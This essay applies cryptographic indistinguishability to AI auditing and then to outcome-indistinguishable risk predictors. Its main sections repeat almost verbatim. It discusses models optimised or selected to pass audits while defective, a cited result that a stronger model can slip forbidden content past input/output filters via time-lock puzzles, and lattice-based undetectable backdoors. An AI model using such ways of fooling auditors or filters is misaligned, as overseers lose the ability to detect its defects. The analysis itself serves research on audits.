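# Cryptographic indistinguishability and AI auditing when the model is stronger than the auditor

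## Indistinguishability in cryptography and the argument from reversed roles

In theoretical cryptography, two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no procedure within a stated limit on computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling which source produced a sample. Cryptographers use this notion to define security. For example, a stream of artificial random bits is good enough to encrypt with if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can tell it from coin tosses.

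AI auditing poses a similar problem. An auditor, who may be a regulator, an outside evaluator or a team inside the developer, tests a model and tries to tell whether it is sound or has a serious defect. The auditor's computing power is limited too, and the model may be more capable than the auditor's tools and staff. If developers optimise a model to pass the tests, the mathematics that protects an encrypted message from an attacker might also hide a defect from the auditor. Whether it does depends on the details of the definitions.

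### The guessing game

A referee tosses a fair coin in private. The referee draws a sample from source X on heads or source Y on tails, and passes it to a procedure D, the distinguisher, which guesses which source it came from. D's advantage is twice its success rate minus one, so it is 0 for blind guessing, which is right half the time, and 1 for a procedure that is always right. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses an equivalent quantity, the distinguishing gap. Suppose D outputs 1 to mean "X", with probability p on samples from X and q on samples from Y. D is then right with probability ½p + ½(1 − q), so its advantage is p − q.

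A toy generator turns a two-bit seed into three bits by appending a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match, so seed 01 becomes 011. It can produce only 000, 011, 101 and 110, each a quarter of the time, whereas three coin tosses produce all eight strings equally often. A distinguisher that answers "generator" whenever the number of ones is even is always right about the generator's strings and right about half of the coin tosses. It is therefore right 75% of the time overall, which gives it an advantage of 0.5. If the distinguisher can read only two of the three bits, its advantage against the same generator is exactly zero, because whichever two it reads, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 come up equally often from both sources.

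The largest advantage an unbounded distinguisher can reach equals the statistical distance between the sources, which is half the sum, over all possible samples, of the absolute difference in their probabilities. In the toy case this distance is 0.5, so no test does better than counting ones. Sources with a tiny statistical distance are statistically indistinguishable, and no amount of computing can reliably tell them apart. Cryptography relies on sources that are far apart statistically but still computationally indistinguishable.

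That gap can be wide at realistic sizes. A generator that expands a 128-bit seed to 256 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. An unlimited distinguisher tries every seed and answers "generator" if one of them yields the sample. A truly random string passes this test with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the distinguisher's advantage is practically 1. But at a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

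More samples do not necessarily help a limited distinguisher. Goldreich's primer includes a theorem that if efficient programs can produce samples from both sources, then indistinguishability on one sample implies indistinguishability on any polynomial number of them. A distinguisher given one sample can generate the others itself, so having s samples raises the best achievable advantage at most about s-fold. For example, a million samples can raise an advantage of one in a trillion to at most about one in a million.

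A distinguisher can also fail because it lacks information. Goldreich gives the example of a man who must call a coin while it is in the air. He may lack data on its motion, or he may have perfect data but no time to process it, and he loses half his bets either way. The theory of pseudorandomness deals with the lack of processing time, but auditors often lack data, which requires a different remedy.

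### One generator, then every attacker

In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed to call a generator good if nobody could feasibly predict its next bit from the bits before it. Andrew Yao then showed that this is equivalent to requiring output that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. In Goldreich's statement of the resulting definition, a pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. For every polynomial-time distinguisher D, which may itself toss coins, and every positive polynomial p, the following must hold once k is large enough:

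| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1] | < 1/p(k)

Here s is a random seed and r is a truly random string as long as G(s).

Most of the definition's strength comes from the order of its quantifiers. The designer first fixes one G, which must then withstand every attacker who knows the program but not the seed. Attackers may also run longer than G does. For example, if G takes k² steps, the definition still allows an attacker who takes k⁶ steps. *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness* justifies this on the practical ground that an adversary will usually invest more effort than the legitimate users do.

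The requirement becomes far weaker if the tests are fixed first and the designer then looks for a generator that passes them. The toy generator above, for example, passes every test that reads two bits. Goldreich makes a similar complaint about the "random number generators" in ordinary software. They pass some ad hoc list of statistical tests, but their users have no assurance that they will pass the next test or work in an untried application.

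If G meets this definition, its output can safely replace coin tosses in any efficient randomised program, because every efficient use of the bits is also a test of them. If the replacement made the program behave noticeably differently on an input that someone could feasibly find, the program and that input would together make a distinguisher, contrary to the definition. This consequence matters later for audits.

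### Generators that may outrun their tests

In derandomisation, a different branch of the theory, the generator gets the larger computing budget. The aim is to turn an algorithm that tosses coins into one that does not. Suppose a randomised algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3 when the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. We can replace its coin tosses with the output of a generator that takes t-bit seeds and shifts the acceptance probability by less than 1/6. The algorithm then accepts on more than half of the seeds when the right answer is yes and on fewer than half when it is no, so running it on all 2ᵗ seeds and taking the majority verdict always gives the right answer. With 20-bit seeds, this takes 1,048,576 runs and no randomness.

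A procedure that already requires 2ᵗ runs can also use a generator that takes time exponential in t. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson built their generators on this observation. A Nisan–Wigderson generator may use more computation than the tests it "fools", or leaves with almost no advantage. It needs its own unproved assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time have no circuits of less than exponential size.

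Fooling a weaker test does no harm here. The test is an ordinary algorithm, such as one that checks whether a number is prime, and nobody will rewrite it in response to the generator. The person who runs the algorithm built or chose the generator, and gets a correct answer because the algorithm could not distinguish the generator's output from random bits. So a generator with more computing power than its test is neither new nor alarming in itself.

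Goldreich notes that if no limit is placed on the generator, generators that fool even very large circuits exist without any hardness assumption. This follows from a counting argument. Suppose a trillion tests are fixed in advance and N strings are then drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a chance of at most 2e^(−0.0002N) that a given test's acceptance rate on the list differs by more than one percentage point from its rate on all strings. For N = 142,000, a trillion times this bound is still below one. Some list of 142,000 strings therefore fools all trillion tests to within a percentage point, however long the strings are. Squaring the number of tests only about doubles the length of the list. An unlimited distinguisher that holds the list would recognise the strings at once.

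Theorists can also do without assumptions when the test has little memory. In the early 1990s, Nisan built a generator with a seed of order log² n bits that fools every polynomial-time test whose memory is logarithmic in the input length n, provided the test reads each random bit only once. *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026) traces the long effort to move from this generator to a complete derandomisation. The goal was to prove that L = BPL. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* explains this equation as the claim that derandomising an algorithm with these limits never increases its memory use by more than a constant factor.

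In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that L = BPL. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post from the day after the release, lists the proof among the main results in a batch of 722 AI-written manuscripts, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a version for the proof checker Lean followed. The theorem does not seem to provide a new generator that fools every small-memory test. A generator with a seed of order log n would give L = BPL, because a machine with little memory could try all the seeds, but the reverse does not follow automatically. Hoza's survey treats derandomisation without a generator as a method in its own right. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which draws on AI readings of the manuscripts, describes a method that replaces generators fooling branching programs, a standard model of small-memory computation.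 On that account, the theorem shows that small-memory algorithms can do without randomness, but it does not identify any new objects that such algorithms cannot recognise.

### The bounded attacker is an assumption

General-purpose generators, which must withstand every efficient attacker, exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post of 4 November, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted P versus NP among the problems AI had not solved. "No bounded attacker can tell" therefore assumes both that attackers have at most a certain amount of computing power and that a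 certain problem can't be solved with that amount. A new algorithm could disprove the second assumption even if attackers gained no computing power.

Lattice cryptography gave a real example in November 2026. Much of it rests on the learning with errors problem. Someone publishes many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small random error added, and cryptographers assume that nobody can feasibly tell these equations from random ones. This is an indistinguishability claim in the sense above. ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys that is designed to resist quantum computers, relies on a structured version of the problem, which repeats algebraic patterns to save space and time. Most web browsers now support ML-KEM.

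On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. A panel of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal research version of its model Claude, on a page quoted in News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. Ignoring constants, n to the power log₂ n rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ as n goes from 256 to 512, whereas a running time of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

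None of this breaks the standard. The constants are enormous, and CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. ML-KEM also gains strength by adding components while n stays at 256, so the improvement does not apply to it directly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells companies that use the standards to do nothing for now, though he thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. The same release strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but leaves open whether improvements will reduce the number of operations needed to break real systems.

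Other assumptions were weakened or refuted in the same half-year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affects no system in production. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a Lean proof. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes time 2^(cn) for formulas with n variables and some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^O(n log log n/√log n), which grows slightly more slowly than any such 2^(cn). Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and CIRG mentions new non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that start from the refutation.

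Such a shift can help an auditor, because breaking a hardness assumption, which in cryptography exposes the defender's secrets, can also expose something hidden in a model. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a way to insert undetectable backdoors into networks. The method depends on the hardness of learning with errors, so a good enough lattice attack would let the auditor detect the backdoors. The November attack is not yet close to that, since it needs a large quantum computer and applies only to structured lattices. However, models found these attacks, and auditors are testing models, so an auditor's estimate of what a model cannot compute may not stay right for long.

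### The argument from reversed roles

The following argument is a reconstruction from the definitions and theorems of cryptography, though parts of it closely resemble published work. In the lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan reports a result by Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues that a model more powerful than the filters on its inputs and outputs can get forbidden content past both. The message is wrapped in a time-lock puzzle, which takes more computation to open than the filter has. The defender is the weaker party in this result. Vaikuntanathan concludes that AI brings cryptographers "different models, different goals, different adversaries", but he does not make a general prediction about audits.

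The strongest form of the argument is as follows. Let source X be the evidence that sound models produce under audit, and source Y the evidence that models with some serious defect produce. The audit is a distinguisher with a limited budget. Cryptographers believe that an efficient generator can fool every efficient test, including tests with a larger budget than its own. An AI developer is in a far better position than such a generator. Its training run may use more computation than the whole audit, in which case the hardness conjectures matter less, since a counting argument is enough to show that a strong enough generator can produce fakes that pass. The developer can also train after learning what the tests are, so it needs to defeat only those tests. Each round of optimisation against the audit removes whatever difference the audit was detecting. In the limit the auditor's advantage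 goes to zero, and cleverer tests with the same budget do not restore it.

An audit with zero advantage would be worthless, not just unreliable. Suppose one model in ten has the defect, and the audit passes 95% of sound models and 20% of defective ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 2.3%. If optimisation raises the pass rate of defective models to 94%, the auditor would pass nearly as many models as if all were sound. Its advantage would fall to 0.01, and a pass would lower the chance of a defect only from 10% to 9.9%.

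The cryptographer's setting and AI auditing differ in who holds which role, and five questions make the difference clear. Vaikuntanathan says cryptographers have a similar habit of asking what access the adversary has, what she wants and what would count as success.

| Role question | Generator for encryption | Generator for derandomisation | AI audit, on the reversed-roles argument |
|---|---|---|---|
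| Who builds the generator? | The defender | Whoever runs the algorithm | The developer, by training |
| Who gains if it passes? | The defender | Whoever runs the algorithm | The developer, perhaps the model |
| Who has more computation? | Possibly the attacker | Usually the generator | The developer or the model |
| Who moves last? | The attacker | The generator's designer | The developer, if training follows the tests |
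| Who holds a secret? | The defender (the seed) | Nobody | The developer or the model, if anyone |

The last column is a worst case, and an auditor can change some of its entries. Keeping the test questions private until training is over gives the auditor both a secret and the last move. The roles also differ in other settings. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a named class can distinguish a predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones, and developers can use it as a quality standard for honest predictors. In ordinary cryptography, the designer of a random number generator may be the hostile party. In interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power, so a stronger party cannot always deceive a weaker one.

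A deeper difficulty for the argument from reversed roles is that every efficient use of a pseudorandom string is also a test of it. Applied to models, this rule implies that if no efficient observer could distinguish a defective model from a sound one, deploying the defective model could not lead to any harm that an efficient observer would notice, because noticing the harm would distinguish the two. If a model passes its audits and later does visible damage, then deployment was a test that it failed. The argument therefore requires deployment to differ from the audit. Deployment may involve more queries, different queries, or a longer period of observation.

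Such gaps arise easily. Suppose a defect appears on one query in ten million. An audit of 10,000 random queries has at most a 0.1% chance of encountering it, while a service that answers a billion queries will encounter it about a hundred times. The auditor's problem here is too few samples and doesn't involve cryptography. This form of the problem seems to me more likely in practice, at least when nobody is deliberately hiding anything.

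## Indistinguishability in cryptography and the argument from reversed roles

In theoretical cryptography, two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no procedure within a stated limit on computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling which source produced a given sample. Cryptographers use this notion to define security. For example, a stream of artificial random bits is good enough for encryption if no feasible attacker can tell it from coin tosses.

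AI auditing has a similar structure. An auditor, who may be a regulator, an outside evaluator or a team inside the developer, tests a model and tries to tell whether it is sound or has a serious defect. The auditor's computing power is also limited, and the model may be more capable than the auditor's tools and staff. If developers optimise a model to pass the tests, the mathematics that protects an encrypted message from an attacker might also protect a defect from the auditor. Whether it does depends on the details of the definitions.

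### The guessing game

A referee privately tosses a fair coin, draws a sample from source X on heads or source Y on tails, and passes it to a procedure D, the distinguisher, which guesses the source. D's advantage is twice its success rate minus one, so it is 0 for blind guessing, which is right half the time, and 1 for a procedure that is always right. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) uses an equivalent quantity, the distinguishing gap, which is the difference between D's probabilities of outputting 1 on the two sources. If D outputs 1 to mean "X", with probability p on samples from X and q on samples from Y, then it is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − q), so its advantage is p − q.

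Suppose a toy generator turns a two-bit seed into three bits by appending a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match, so that seed 01 becomes 011. The generator can produce only 000, 011, 101 and 110, each a quarter of the time, whereas three coin tosses produce all eight strings equally often. A distinguisher that answers "generator" whenever the number of ones is even is always right about the generator's strings and right about half of the coin-toss strings. It is therefore right 75% of the time, which gives it an advantage of 0.5. If the distinguisher can read only two of the three bits, its advantage falls to zero even though the strings are generated in the same way, because any two bits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11 under both sources.

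The largest advantage any distinguisher can reach, even with unlimited computation, equals the statistical distance between the sources, which is half the sum, over all possible samples, of the absolute difference in their probabilities. In the toy case this distance is 0.5, so no test can do better than counting ones. Sources with a tiny statistical distance are statistically indistinguishable, and no amount of computation can tell them apart. Cryptography relies on sources that are far apart statistically but still computationally indistinguishable.

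That gap can be wide at realistic sizes. A generator that expands a 128-bit seed to 256 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power can try every seed and answer "generator" if one of them produces the sample. A uniformly random string matches one of the generator's outputs with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the distinguisher's advantage is practically 1. But at a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

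More samples do not necessarily help a limited distinguisher. By a theorem in Goldreich's primer, if efficient programs can produce samples from both sources, then in the standard setting indistinguishability on one sample implies indistinguishability on any polynomial number of samples. A distinguisher with one sample can generate the rest itself, so having s samples raises the best achievable advantage by a factor of at most about s. With a million samples, an advantage of one in a trillion grows to at most about one in a million.

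A distinguisher can also fail because it lacks information. Goldreich illustrates this with a man who must call a coin while it is still in the air. He wins only half his bets whether he lacks data on the coin's motion or has perfect data but no time to process it. The theory of pseudorandomness deals with the lack of processing time, but auditors often lack data, which requires different remedies.

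### One generator, then every attacker

In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed to call a generator good if nobody could feasibly predict its next bit from the bits before it. Andrew Yao then showed that this is equivalent to requiring output that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. In Goldreich's statement of the resulting definition, a pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. For every polynomial-time distinguisher D, which may itself toss coins, and every positive polynomial p, the following must hold once k is large enough:

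| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1] | < 1/p(k)

Here s is a random seed and r is a truly random string as long as G(s).

The definition is strong mainly because of the order of its quantifiers. The designer first fixes one G, which must then withstand every attacker the definition allows, and these attackers know the program but not the seed. They may also run longer than G does. If G takes k² steps, an attacker may take k⁶. *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness* justifies this on practical grounds, because an adversary will usually invest more effort than the legitimate users do.

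The requirement becomes far weaker if the tests come first and the designer then looks for a generator that passes them. The toy generator above passes every test that reads two bits but fails an obvious test that reads three. Goldreich similarly complains that the "random number generators" in ordinary software pass some ad hoc list of statistical tests but give users no assurance that they will pass another test or work in an untried application.

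Under this definition, a generator that passes all efficient tests is safe in all efficient uses, which matters for audits. The reason is that every efficient use of the generator's bits is also a test of them. Suppose an efficient randomised program uses the output of G in place of coin tosses. If the program then behaved noticeably differently on inputs that anyone could feasibly find, the program and its input together would make a distinguisher, which the definition rules out.

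### Generators that may outrun their tests

In derandomisation, another branch of the theory, the generator is allowed more computation than the distinguisher. The aim is to turn an algorithm that tosses coins into one that does not. Suppose a randomised algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3 when the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. Suppose also that replacing its coin tosses with the output of a generator with t-bit seeds changes the acceptance probability by less than 1/6. The acceptance rate over all 2ᵗ seeds then stays on the correct side of one half, so running the algorithm with the generator's output for every seed and taking the majority answer always gives the right result. With 20-bit seeds, this takes 1,048,576 runs.

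If a procedure already makes 2ᵗ runs, its generator can also take time exponential in t. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson built their generators on this observation. A Nisan–Wigderson generator may use more computation than the tests it "fools", that is, leaves with almost no advantage. It needs its own unproved assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time have no circuits of less than exponential size.

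Fooling a weaker test does no harm here. The test is an ordinary algorithm, such as one that checks whether a number is prime, and nobody rewrites it in response to the generator. The person who runs the algorithm also chose the generator, and gets a correct answer because the algorithm cannot distinguish the generator's output from random bits. So a generator with more computing power than its test is not new or alarming in itself.

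Goldreich notes that if the generator is unlimited, generators that fool even very large circuits exist without any hardness assumption. A counting argument shows why. Suppose we fix a trillion tests in advance and then draw a list of N random strings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, limits the chance that a given test's verdict rate on the list differs from its rate on truly random strings by more than one percentage point to at most 2e^(−0.0002N). For N = 142,000, that chance multiplied by a trillion is below one, so some list of 142,000 strings fools all trillion tests to within a percentage point, however long the strings are. Squaring the number of tests only about doubles the list. An unlimited distinguisher that has the list would recognise the strings at once.

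Theorists can also do without assumptions when the test has little memory. In the early 1990s, Nisan built a generator with a seed of order log² n bits, where n is the input length. It fools every polynomial-time test that has memory logarithmic in n and reads each random bit only once. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, trace the long effort to move from this result to a complete derandomisation. The target was L = BPL, which Hoza, in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, explains as the claim that derandomising a logarithmic-memory algorithm never requires more than a constant-factor increase in memory.

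In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that L = BPL. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post from the day after the release, lists the proof among the main results in a batch of 722 AI-written manuscripts, and the blog's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a version for the proof checker Lean followed. The theorem does not seem to provide a new generator that fools every small-memory test. A generator with a seed of order log n would give L = BPL, because a machine with little memory could try all the seeds, but L = BPL does not automatically give such a generator. Hoza's survey treats derandomisation without a generator as a separate method. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which is based on AI readings of the manuscripts, describes a method that replaces generators fooling branching programs, a standard model of small-memory computation. On that account,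 the theorem shows that small-memory algorithms can do without randomness, but it does not provide any new objects that such algorithms cannot recognise.

### The bounded attacker is an assumption

General-purpose generators, which must withstand every efficient attacker, exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a 4 November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted P versus NP among the problems AI had not solved. "No bounded attacker can tell" is therefore shorthand for two beliefs, that attackers have no more than a certain amount of computing power and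 that a certain problem is infeasible to solve with that amount. A new algorithm can overturn the second belief even if attackers gain no computing power.

Lattice cryptography provided an example in November 2026. Much of it relies on the problem of learning with errors, in which someone publishes many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small random error added. Cryptographers assume that nobody can feasibly tell these equations from random ones, which is an indistinguishability claim in the cryptographic sense. A structured version of the problem, which repeats algebraic patterns to save space and time, underlies ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys. ML-KEM should resist quantum computers, and most web browsers now support it.

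On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal research version of its model Claude, according to the company page quoted in News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). Several members of a panel of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier. The panel's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Ignoring constants, n to the power log₂ n rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ as n goes from 256 to 512, while 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

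None of this breaks the standard. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on even the smallest version of ML-KEM, vastly more than older attacks need. ML-KEM also gains strength by adding components while n stays at 256, so the improvement does not apply to it directly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells companies that use the standards to do nothing for now, but wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the keys. The same release strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but leaves open whether improvements will make real systems easier to break.

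Other assumptions were weakened or refuted in the same half-year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks, but affects no system in production. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a Lean proof. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes at least 2^(cn) time for formulas with n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^O(n log log n/√log n), which grows slightly more slowly than any such 2^(cn). Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and CIRG mentions new non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that build on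 the refutation.

Such a shift can help an auditor, because breaking a hardness assumption can expose something hidden in a model, whereas in cryptography it exposes the defender's secrets. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions a way to insert undetectable backdoors into networks that depends on the hardness of learning with errors, so a good enough lattice attack might let the auditor detect them. The November attack is not close to doing this yet, since it needs a large quantum computer and applies only to structured lattices. But models found these attacks, and models are also what auditors test, so an auditor's estimate of what a model cannot compute may soon be out of date.

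### The argument from reversed roles

The following argument is reconstructed from the definitions and theorems of cryptography, though parts of it closely resemble published work. Vaikuntanathan's lecture slides, *Cryptography and AI*, report a result by Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues that a model more powerful than the filters on its inputs and outputs can get around both. The method uses time-lock puzzles, which take more computation to open than the filters have available. The defender is the weaker party in this result, but the slides do not make a general prediction about audits.

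The strongest form of the argument treats the audit as a distinguisher with limited computation, which has to tell evidence produced by sound models from evidence produced by models with a serious defect. Cryptographers believe that an efficient generator can fool every efficient test, including tests that use more computation than the generator does. An AI developer is in a far better position than such a generator. Its training run may use more computation than the whole audit, and counting arguments show that fakes are available to a strong enough generator without any unproven assumption about computational hardness. The developer can also train after learning what the tests are, so it needs to defeat only those tests. Each round of optimisation against the audit removes whatever difference the audit was detecting. In the limit the auditor's advantage goes to zero, and if the fakes fool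 every test the auditor has enough computation to run, cleverer tests within the same limit do not restore it.

An audit with zero advantage would be worthless, because its result would not change the estimated chance that a model is defective. Suppose one model in ten has the defect, and the audit passes 95% of sound models and 20% of defective ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 2.3%. If optimisation raises the pass rate of defective models to 94%, the auditor's advantage falls to 0.01, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.9%.

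The cryptographer's setting differs from this one in who holds which position, and five questions make the difference clear. Vaikuntanathan says cryptographers have a similar habit of asking what access the adversary has, what she wants and what measures her success.

| Role question | Generator for encryption | Generator for derandomisation | AI audit, on the reversed-roles argument |
|---|---|---|---|
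| Who builds the generator? | The defender | Whoever runs the algorithm | The developer, by training |
| Who gains if it passes? | The defender | Whoever runs the algorithm | The developer, perhaps the model |
| Who has more computation? | Possibly the attacker | Often the generator | The developer or the model |
| Who moves last? | The attacker | The generator's designer | The developer, if training follows the tests |
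| Who holds a secret? | The defender (the seed) | Nobody | The developer or the model, if anyone |

The audit column describes a worst case, and an auditor can change some of its entries. An auditor who keeps the test questions private until training is over has a secret and moves last. The roles also vary across settings. Developers can use outcome indistinguishability as a quality standard for honest predictors. It requires that no test in a named class can tell a predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones. In ordinary cryptography, the designer of a random number generator may be the hostile party. In interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power, so the stronger party does not always get away with deception.

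The argument from reversed roles faces a deeper difficulty. Every efficient use of a pseudorandom string is also a test of it, and the same rule applies to models. If no efficient observer could distinguish a defective model from a sound one in any setting, then deploying the defective model could not lead to any extra harm that an efficient observer would notice, because noticing the harm would distinguish the two. A model that passes audits and later does visible damage has failed a test in deployment. The argument therefore works only if deployment differs from the audit. Deployment may involve more queries, different queries, or a longer period.

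Such gaps arise easily. Suppose a defect appears on one query in ten million. An audit of 10,000 random queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a service that answers a billion queries will produce it about a hundred times. The auditor in this example has too few samples, and no cryptography is involved. When nobody is deliberately hiding anything, this is probably the more common way for an audit to miss a defect.

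### What a prediction of failure needs

The definition of indistinguishability specifies what it would mean for a model to fool an auditor, but predicting that models will do so requires five further premises.

1. A bad model that passes exists. This is the cheapest of the premises, since a sufficiently rare defect will do. It is still vaguer than its counterpart in cryptography, where the reference source is a run of fair coin tosses and everyone agrees on what that is. Vaikuntanathan's slides remark that researchers have many attacks on aligned models and still no definition of alignment.

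2. The system has the capacity to be that model. A fake may exist as a mathematical function and be too large or too deep for the network in question. AISI raises this about models that might hide messages in their text: cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has available, so it is unclear whether a network could learn them.

3. Something rewards passing. Training on scores that resemble the audit would do it, but so would mere selection. Suppose a developer makes 20 defective candidates, an audit catches each with a probability of 90%, independently, and the developer releases any that passes. The chance that at least one gets through is 88%, though nobody trained a model to deceive.

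4. Training finds it. Sound models pass audits too, so a reward for passing does not by itself favour the defective ones. There has to be some reason why the search ends at a fake, for instance that the defect also earns reward elsewhere or that soundness is harder to learn. Cryptographers never face this question, because they design their generators by hand and prove from a stated assumption that the design works. AISI doubts, in the case of hidden messages, that gradient descent, the usual training method, would give a network any incentive to learn the trick. This looks like the hardest premise to establish, and theorems about indistinguishability are silent on it.

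5. The auditor cannot improve its access. An attacker on an encryption scheme has no way to demand the seed, but a regulator may be able to demand a model's weights, its training records or more queries. In the toy game, permission to read one more bit took the best advantage from zero to 0.5. Weights are less obliging than bits, and an auditor who cannot work out what they compute may gain little from holding them.

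## Risk predictors built to pass a bounded auditor

Learning theorists have studied a setting that guarantees two of these premises: the builder's only goal is a model that passes, and a simple procedure always finds one. The models are risk predictors, which assign a probability to an event in one person's life, such as surviving a cancer for five years or repaying a loan. The reference source is also clear, because five years later each patient has either survived or died.

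A predicted probability of surviving five years is harder to check, because each patient lives through those years only once. If the file records only age and tumour shape, many patients have identical files, and an auditor can compare the prediction with their survival rate. If the file includes a genome, every patient is unique, so there is no group whose survival rate the auditor can use. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, therefore asked whether an observer with limited computation could distinguish real outcomes from outcomes generated using the predicted probabilities.

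### The medical board

Their example is a medical board that audits a program that estimates five-year survival under a given treatment. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. Either the outcomes are historical, or a computer has generated them from the program's predictions, writing "survived" with probability 0.7 for a patient whose prediction is 0.7. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind it received.

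Let i be a patient drawn at random, r(i) the true probability of survival and p(i) the prediction. Let y be the real outcome, with 1 for survival, and y′ an outcome generated from p(i). The true probabilities may all be 0 or 1, so the definition does not depend on whether survival is really a matter of chance. For a class of tests and a tolerance ε, the predictor p is outcome indistinguishable if every test A in the class satisfies

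| Pr[A(i, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, y′; p) = 1] | ≤ ε

The left side is A's advantage. With ε = 0.01, no test in the class can guess the source of an outcome correctly more than 50.5% of the time. In comments on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Oded Goldreich describes the basic version as ordinary computational indistinguishability for pairs that share their first element, which here is the file. He adds that neither the predictor nor the distinguisher has access to r.

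The p after the semicolon stands for whatever the board may see of the predictor, and there are four levels:

- With no access, the board sees only the file and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the prediction for that patient.
- With query access, which the paper calls oracle access, it can ask for the prediction for any patient, including an invented one who differs from the real patient in a single respect.
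- With code access, it can read the whole program.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, extend the scheme from yes-or-no outcomes to outcomes with many possible values.

### Calibration within groups

At each of the two lower levels, passing is essentially equivalent to satisfying a fairness condition. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined both conditions in 2018. Multi-accuracy, which corresponds to no access, requires the average prediction to match the survival rate within every group in a named collection. Suppose a test outputs 1 if the patient belongs to a group S and survived. On real outcomes, it outputs 1 with probability equal to the group's share of all patients times the group's survival rate. On generated outcomes, the group's average prediction replaces the survival rate. The test's advantage is therefore the error in the group's average prediction times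 the group's share of patients.

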